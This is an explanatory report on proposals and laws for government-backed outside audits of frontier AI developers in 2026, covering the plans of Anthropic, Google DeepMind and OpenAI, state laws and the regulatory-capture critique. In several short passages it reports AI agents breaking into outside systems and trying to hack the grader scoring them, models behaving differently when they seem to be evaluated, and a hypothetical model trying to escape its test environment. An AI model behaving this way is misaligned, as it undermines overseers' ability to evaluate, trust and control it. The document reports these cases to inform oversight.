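# Government-backed third-party audits of frontier AI companies, and the regulatory-capture objection

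## What a government-backed audit of an AI company would be

In a government-backed audit of an AI company, an outside body checks the company's models, practices or claims against a stated standard, and the state pays for the audit, requires it, or licenses the auditors. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies backed outside checks on their most advanced models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress to make them mandatory. Critics replied that the companies would shape such a system to their own advantage.

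The audits would cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of tests. The paper contains the fullest design for such audits so far, and its more than forty authors include staff of organisations that would probably do the auditing. It largely excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

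### Evaluation, audit and embedded evaluator

Suppose a company called Halden plans to release a model, Halden 4, in June. In its published safety policy, Halden promises not to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It also promises to store the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) so that no single employee can copy them.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers build a mock company network, give Halden 4 forty attempts to break in, and count three successes. The result shows how the model performed under those conditions, but not whether three successes are too many or whether customers will get the version that was tested.

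An audit starts from the promises. The auditor reads the evaluation, compares the tested version with the one due for release, finds out who approved the release and when, and then goes looking for an employee who can copy the weights alone. Suppose there is one. The auditor's report then finds that Halden kept its first promise and broke its second. The evaluation was one input to that report. Brundage and colleagues divide the auditor's work into verifying the company's own claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, and they want both to rest on deep access to information that the public never sees. (They call the second task "evaluation" too, which is a wider use of the word than a test of a model.)

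An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company. At Halden, she arrives in January, during training. In March she notices in the engineers' messages that the half-trained model tried to reach a server outside its test environment, and that the team patched the hole and carried on. A test of the finished model in May could easily miss this, and so could an auditor who sees only the final paperwork. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the job as verifying that a company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the training process as well as the finished model. It cites as a precedent the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by late November.

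People use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely in public debate. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as people who audit systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification by outsiders. A politician who calls for "independent evaluation" may therefore mean anything from a single test to outside staff based permanently at the company.

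Evaluations alone are weak evidence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed whom the model appeared to be talking to. When that person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to spot in newer models, which no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older models sometimes did. An audit that relies on evaluations has the same problem, but it can also use records and interviews, which don't depend on how the model behaves under test.

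Audits vary widely in how much they prove, so the public learns little from hearing only that a company "passed an audit." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor has checked enough to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say that nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

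### What "government-sponsored" can mean

The phrase covers three arrangements, which a law can combine or keep separate.

The state may pay the auditor, and in the purest version it also employs the auditor. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both government bodies. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would make such tests compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious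 cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

The state may instead license third-party auditors, which settles who is qualified to do the work but not who pays for it. Under Amodei's legislative plan of 30 November, either state agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). California moved towards licensing in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

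Finally, the state may require an audit and leave the company to hire and pay the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Jefferson Public Radio notes that evaluators already contract with the companies whose products they check. A requirement with no rules on payment would leave that practice in place.

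Not all government involvement amounts to a government-backed audit. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Companies can decline, and the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### The objection in two sentences

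Regulatory capture occurs when the design or operation of regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. It can take two forms. In barrier-raising capture, established companies obtain rules that are harder for their competitors to meet. In corrosive capture, the industry weakens the rules or keeps officials from enforcing them.

Halden can illustrate both. An audit that cost every developer ten million dollars a year would be a minor expense for Halden but might put a start-up out of business. An audit by a firm that Halden picks, pays and can drop the next year might not constrain Halden at all. A single badly designed system could be costly for newcomers and still fail to constrain the company it was meant to check.

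### The earlier proposal: Altman's testimony of May 2023

Proposals of this kind predate the events of 2026. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards in the form of tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model meets those standards.

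The written version of *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) is milder. It suggests that the government "consider" a combination of licensing or registration, and registration is a much lighter burden than licensing.

Both sides of the later dispute came up at the hearing. Altman said that the rules should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source developers, and that the threshold could be based on computing power or, preferably, capability. Senator Lindsey Graham asked why he was so willing to have an agency at all. Senator Cory Booker raised the concentration of the industry in a few firms. Altman replied that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also a benefit, because the authorities would have fewer developers to watch. A reader who suspects capture through barriers to entry will hear a market leader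 presenting a closed market as convenient for the regulator. But if only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, the market would be narrow with or without a licence, and Altman was just describing it.

No licensing agency followed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Altman's 2023 proposal and Amodei's plan both involve licences, but Altman's would have required developers to hold one before they could lawfully build above the threshold, while Amodei's would license the auditors. The objection that licensing raises barriers to entry is therefore weaker against Amodei's plan. It still has some force because, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the plan would also let the government block models it judges unsafe.

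### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long series of computer actions on their own, broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He also predicts that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery. Amodei heads Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened there. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the targets of that year's attacks included business and government websites.

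These incidents matter for audits because they happened during evaluations, which were supposed to reveal danger before it reached anyone outside. They also happened inside the companies, so checking only released products would have been too late.

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and proposed using embedded evaluators to check that companies kept any promise to do so. Later that month he, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety, and Trump has spoken of "self-policing".

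Congress, meanwhile, had passed no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still changing at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the bill's Democratic author was adding audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, and that her Republican co-author had not signed on. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House. Lawmakers also disagree about preemption, or whether a federal law should displace the states' own AI laws.

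### A small profession and five open questions

Any of these schemes would need auditors, and there are few. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $7.5 million around its launch and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. In November, Anthropic alone was preparing to move more than 100 employees onto alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved, InfoCom reports. That is at least seven times AVERI's planned staff. AVERI is one of several such bodies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The shortage is severe by the standard of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every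 role on the development team, because a role without a counterpart goes unaudited.

Whether a government-backed audit would restrain the companies or serve them depends on the answers to five questions of design.

1. Which companies must undergo an audit? A low threshold burdens small and open developers, while a badly drawn high one can let a dangerous model through.
2. Who writes the standards? Much of the relevant expertise sits inside the companies that the standards would bind.
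3. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays? An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy.
4. What may the auditor see, and what may the auditor publish? Companies have real secrets to protect, and they can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding.
5. What happens after a failed audit? The answer could be a private letter, a public report, a fine or a halt to the release.

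## What the company leaders propose

Between June and November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published plans for outside checks on frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared each plan to an existing institution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates Wall Street under federal supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI favors a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

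The comparisons give a fair idea of what each man has in mind, but they are less accurate about what his plan would do. For instance, Amodei's detailed proposal is looser than aircraft certification, and OpenAI has suggested a mandatory federal test that a model could fail and still go on sale.

### The case for outside checks

Amodei gave the simplest reason for outside audits on 30 November, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a critic of the companies, quotes the line in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and finds it conclusive.

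Competition makes the problem worse. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. A company that stops to run more tests loses ground to companies that don't. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Even an honest, careful developer has a reason to hurry while it can't see what the others are doing. If every developer had to pass the same outside check, being cautious would put a developer at less of a disadvantage. Amodei concludes that only a law can secure compliance across the industry, as UA.News' *A six-week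 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he now wanted binding rules after years of asking mainly for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear how the dangers would show up or how best to test for them, so a testing law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real hazards. Disclosure rules could provide evidence for a better law later. He thinks that evidence now exists, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity.

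His change of position is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) already argued that the industry needed effective outside testing. The new elements in 2026 are mandatory testing and a government power to stop a release.

OpenAI also makes a democratic argument in the blueprint for a federal law that it published in early June. The company argues that representative governments should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. Khan (2026), who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces and annotates the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan replies that a government that merely ratifies the companies' proposals would not live up to that principle, and that it would need enough expertise to write its own.

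### Amodei's June plan

Amodei compares AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

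Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside the essay, gives the details. It covers a developer only if the developer trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Suppose that Halden, the invented company from the previous section, used 3 × 10^25 operations to train Halden 4, but earns only $300 million a year from AI and spends $700 million a year on AI research and development. The framework wouldn't cover Halden, however dangerous Halden 4 may be, because the company is below both financial thresholds. If its research and development spending rose to $1.1 billion a year, the framework would cover it.

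Halden would then have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, it would also have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine Halden's most capable models and question the company about its safeguards. It would then publish a review stating whether it agrees with Halden's main conclusions and whether Halden's redactions were justified.

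Anthropic's framework would not require AI companies to get approval before releasing a model, whereas the FAA must certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. The evaluator would review Halden's latest risk report, but Halden could release Halden 4 without waiting for the review. If something were wrong, the agency in charge could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until Halden corrects the fault, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic eventually wants a power to block releases, but its framework lets lawmakers start with lighter rules and tighten them as models improve and the auditing profession grows. Axios, by contrast, describes Amodei as wanting that power from the first day.

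Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, to prevent political favouritism and overreach. One option is to make the agency go to court for every penalty. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. It could step in only if:

- the required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the evaluator was not independent or competent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
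- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Now suppose Halden's evaluator judges Halden 4 acceptably safe, and Halden agrees. Officials who think both are wrong could act only if they found a fault in the evaluator or the process. This protects companies from a hostile or partisan agency, but it also makes the evaluator's verdict close to final. The choice of evaluator therefore matters a great deal, and by default the developer makes it.

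Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop around for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators, for example on the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also raises the possibility of licensing evaluators, and would like a government agency to become able to carry out the full evaluations itself, perhaps eventually replacing private evaluators. These are suggestions for lawmakers to consider, while the firm requirement is that the developer engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in it and no major conflict of interest.

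### Embedded evaluators and speed limits

In September, Amodei went beyond tests and called for a slowdown in three steps. First, frontier developers would host embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of the other frontier developers. OpenAI then made the same commitment, according to thezvi. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

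He put the evaluators first because the rest of the plan depends on them. A rival can see when a company releases a model, but not how fast the company is working on the next one.

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. The rules on testing and on blocking a release would stay much the same as in the June plan.

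The earlier assessments address a risk that the aviation comparison doesn't cover. Unlike an aircraft that is still being designed, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the summer's break-ins showed.

Anthropic has also adopted its own speed limit. Amodei promises, in a passage of his essay quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay is meant to prevent each new model from starting work on its successor at once, and to give human researchers time to study it. Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the essay. Outsiders have no obvious way to confirm that Anthropic is keeping this promise, but an embedded evaluator could check what the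 new model is doing during the 14 days.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller-scale research continues, UA.News reports. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on safeguards was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic itself decides what counts as satisfactory, an arrangement that Amodei's proposed law is meant to replace.

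### Hassabis's standards body

In a plan published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a federally overseen standards body for frontier AI, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation. The body would write the test procedures and carry out tests relevant to national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. It could also encourage a market of third-party auditors to help with assessments and design new tests.

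Under the plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update as the technology improved. Any lab with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", wherever it came from and whether its models were open or closed. Other models would be exempt. Hassabis gives models from start-ups and universities as examples, but even a ten-person start-up would have to join if its model reached the threshold.

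At first, labs would share models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so a lab could comply by handing over its model the day before launch. The tests would check for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safety controls. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", the government could require frontier models to pass it before they are deployed in the US market.

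In that final form, Hassabis's plan is stricter than Anthropic's framework, because a model that fails never reaches American customers. Hassabis says that the change from the voluntary phase "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but he doesn't say who decides that they work, or by when. He also doesn't say what would happen during the voluntary phase if a developer released a model that had done badly.

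Hassabis's proposal would give the labs considerable influence at the start. He wants them consulted on the first tests, though he expects the body eventually to create its own and keep them secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. He thinks the money would "likely mostly" have to come from industry, because the body would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he doesn't specify their share of the seats, so his proposal would allow the large labs to hold a majority.

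Hassabis suggests that the same body might later coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough. He and Amodei therefore both see auditing as groundwork for controlling the pace of development, but Hassabis would give the job to an organisation funded largely by the companies it would be slowing down.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has made more proposals than the other two companies, and they fit together less well. Its April set of policy ideas included auditing. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought some of the concrete suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good. It says another commentator complained of the gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms to achieve them.

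The June blueprint would require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety requirements, including whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. It would also require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each frontier model before release. Khan points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that developers could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

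So if CAISI found in May that Halden 4 could break into well-defended company networks, Halden could still release it in June. The main deterrent would be the courts, since OpenAI accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms with no blanket exemption. But Khan notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. CAISI would have much less power than the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

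The blueprint would also copy requirements from the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then displace the state versions. Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, accepts preemption of state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its strongest recommendations, and only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can add to.

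OpenAI has called for stronger powers internationally. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes a proposal by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. In a later Financial Times article, which Axios summarised in July, Altman called for a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A developer without a certificate might then lose customers abroad, but CAISI still couldn't stop it from releasing a model in the US. The international and domestic proposals are compatible, but it would be odd for the international check to be stricter than the American one.

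In early September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that he had expected lawmakers to act after his 2023 testimony, but that it "appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things". Twelve days later, Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

Altman's most recent proposal came on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they propose that the limits change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer be required to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold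 of capability.

OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model gets a lower number. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures over time.

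Perplexity is conveniently a single number, but it depends on the text used to measure it. A children's story is easier to predict than a page of obscure chemistry, so a developer could avoid crossing a threshold by choosing harder text, which would make its model appear less capable than it is. An outside auditor would have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the measurement. Even then, perplexity would only show when a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI wants the criteria for going beyond the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, and it concedes that interpreting shared standards will always take some judgement.

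### Praise, and talks on a joint body

Hassabis's plan got the warmest reception. Axios reports that Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, a longtime rival, publicly praised it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent" and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. This praise commits them to little, because the plan begins with voluntary reviews. A company can praise it without deciding whether to submit a model, help pay for the body or accept a failing grade.

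Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing labs before he published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes him as saying that the signals from the administration were "very positive" and that the other lab leaders agreed at a high level. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

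At the time, the administration publicly championed deregulation and resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, Axios reported, but officials admitted privately that they could not leave the industry entirely alone. They had stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

There is little sign that the talks have produced common standards. On 30 November, with a month left of Hassabis's timetable, OpenAI was still arguing that the industry needed common standards and complaining that it didn't know which ones its rivals followed. The companies have made more progress on the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September, but it leaves the design of a standards body unsettled.

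### Critics who want stronger checks

Some critics think the plans require too little of the companies. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports, and agrees with Amodei that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. But he doubts the proposed rules would hold back a company that wanted to get around them. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. As evidence, he says Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. An auditor who checked only the legal document could give the company a clean report without looking at the rules that guide its decisions.

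Mowshowitz makes a similar point about testing. The major labs already test their models before release and bring in third parties, so a law that merely required this would change little. He wants Anthropic to explain how the tests would constrain the labs. Amodei has part of an answer, because his regulator could ban a release, but the finding that would trigger a ban remains vague. Anthropic's June framework refers to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" without giving a number or test for it, which leaves plenty of room for an evaluator to be lenient. Mowshowitz also thinks that embedded evaluators are getting less access than the companies promised.

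These complaints reflect a larger disagreement. Amodei believes that careful engineering and a moderate slowdown can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, an auditor could honestly confirm that a company had met every standard, and the public would still be in danger. Fixing that would require a higher standard, because no choice of auditor or source of funding would be enough.

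Khan finds more practical weaknesses in OpenAI's blueprint. The annual audit would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several provisions rely on the term. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or the progress of AI systems at improving themselves. OpenAI would have CAISI work out the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. If Congress displaced state laws before those methods existed, there could be a period with no working rules at either the state or federal level.

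Khan also questions whether the country needs a new profession of private auditors. She suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to examine, a government-run assessment could be faster to set up and more independent. This argument is strongest while the number of labs stays small. It assumes that the government can hire the necessary experts and obtain the models and testing methods, which Khan says it currently lacks.

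### Who would pay

None of the plans from June and July commits the state to paying outside auditors. Anthropic comes closest, listing government funding and a common fund paid for by industry as possible ways to keep evaluators financially independent of the companies. If lawmakers adopted neither, a developer that engaged an evaluator would presumably pay for it. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors, while CAISI, as a government body, would presumably test models at public expense. The leaders mainly ask the state to require audits, and in Amodei's case to license the auditors, with much less emphasis on public funding.

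The table compares the June and July plans. Amodei's November principles keep the choice between agencies and licensed private testers, and add embedded evaluators.

| | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI's June blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits? | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | A new standards body, working with federal agencies and National Laboratories | A private auditor every year; CAISI before each release |
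| Who pays? | Undecided; government money and an industry fund are both options | Probably industry for the most part | The developer, by implication, for the annual audit; the state, by implication, for CAISI's tests |
| Who appoints the auditor? | The developer, unless lawmakers choose random assignment | The standards body does the review; the plan is silent on who appoints its board | The developer, for the annual audit |
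| Voluntary or mandatory? | Mandatory | Voluntary at first, mandatory later with no date set | Mandatory |
| Power to block a release? | Yes, in four risk areas, though lawmakers could start with something weaker | None at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | None for CAISI |
| Who is exempt? | Developers below the computing threshold, or below both financial thresholds | Any model that scores below the frontier benchmarks | Developers that are not "large"; Khan finds the threshold undefined |

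## Audit duties already in law or agreed

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and its requirement starts in 2028. California has passed laws about AI auditors, but its law on designated auditors doesn't oblige any company to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, which would create a national requirement, is still a bill in the House of Representatives. Six leading companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody can enforce that agreement.

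| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Nobody | Large developers need a yearly compliance audit; very large ones also need continuing assessment | The six signatories, by promise |
| Who accredits the auditor? | Nobody | A state agency | Nobody for the compliance audit; the Commerce Department for the continuing assessment | Nobody |
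| Who pays? | The developer | Whoever hires the auditor, including the company under assessment | The developer, though only by implication for the continuing assessment | The company, by implication |
| What is published? | A summary and a redacted report | No findings about companies; auditors report their methods to the state | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing; the auditor reports to a board committee |
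| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None for developers; an auditor can lose its designation | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | None |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois went further by adding a yearly audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The details come from the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*),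 which lawmakers could still amend before Pritzker signed it.

The audit requirement applies only to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, counting its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Halden, the invented company from earlier, is exempt because it used only 3 × 10^25 operations for Halden 4. Suppose it trains Halden 5 with 2 × 10^26 operations while its total revenue stays at $300 million. Halden would have to publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it still wouldn't need an auditor.

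A developer above both thresholds picks its own auditor, and no agency licenses the auditors. The bill requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which it doesn't name. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, a developer that disliked the report could hire a different auditor the next year.

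The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, chiefly the requirement to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Breaking one's own framework is a violation, so if Halden were large enough for the law to apply, Illinois could fine it over the employee who could copy the weights alone despite its promise. But Halden could pass the next audit by rewriting the framework to let three named employees each copy the weights alone and publishing a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise less.

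The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the engrossed bill appears to let the company redact their copy too. If so, officials would have little means of checking whether the company had redacted something merely because it was embarrassing.

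Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must be audited.

The bill also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers. If it didn't qualify and the company didn't disclose it, an auditor could still truthfully report that the company had disclosed every incident the law required.

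### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act does not require yearly independent audits. Neither does SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts both with the Illinois law, which does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended RAISE Act with SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act as rules under which developers generally assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. A developer in New York may bring in outside assessors, but the law does not require an auditor to confirm that the developer's disclosures are true.

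The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives outsiders a larger role. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models, but not to audits. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

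### California

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, creates a California state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California does not yet require anyone to use them. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. Applicants must show their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

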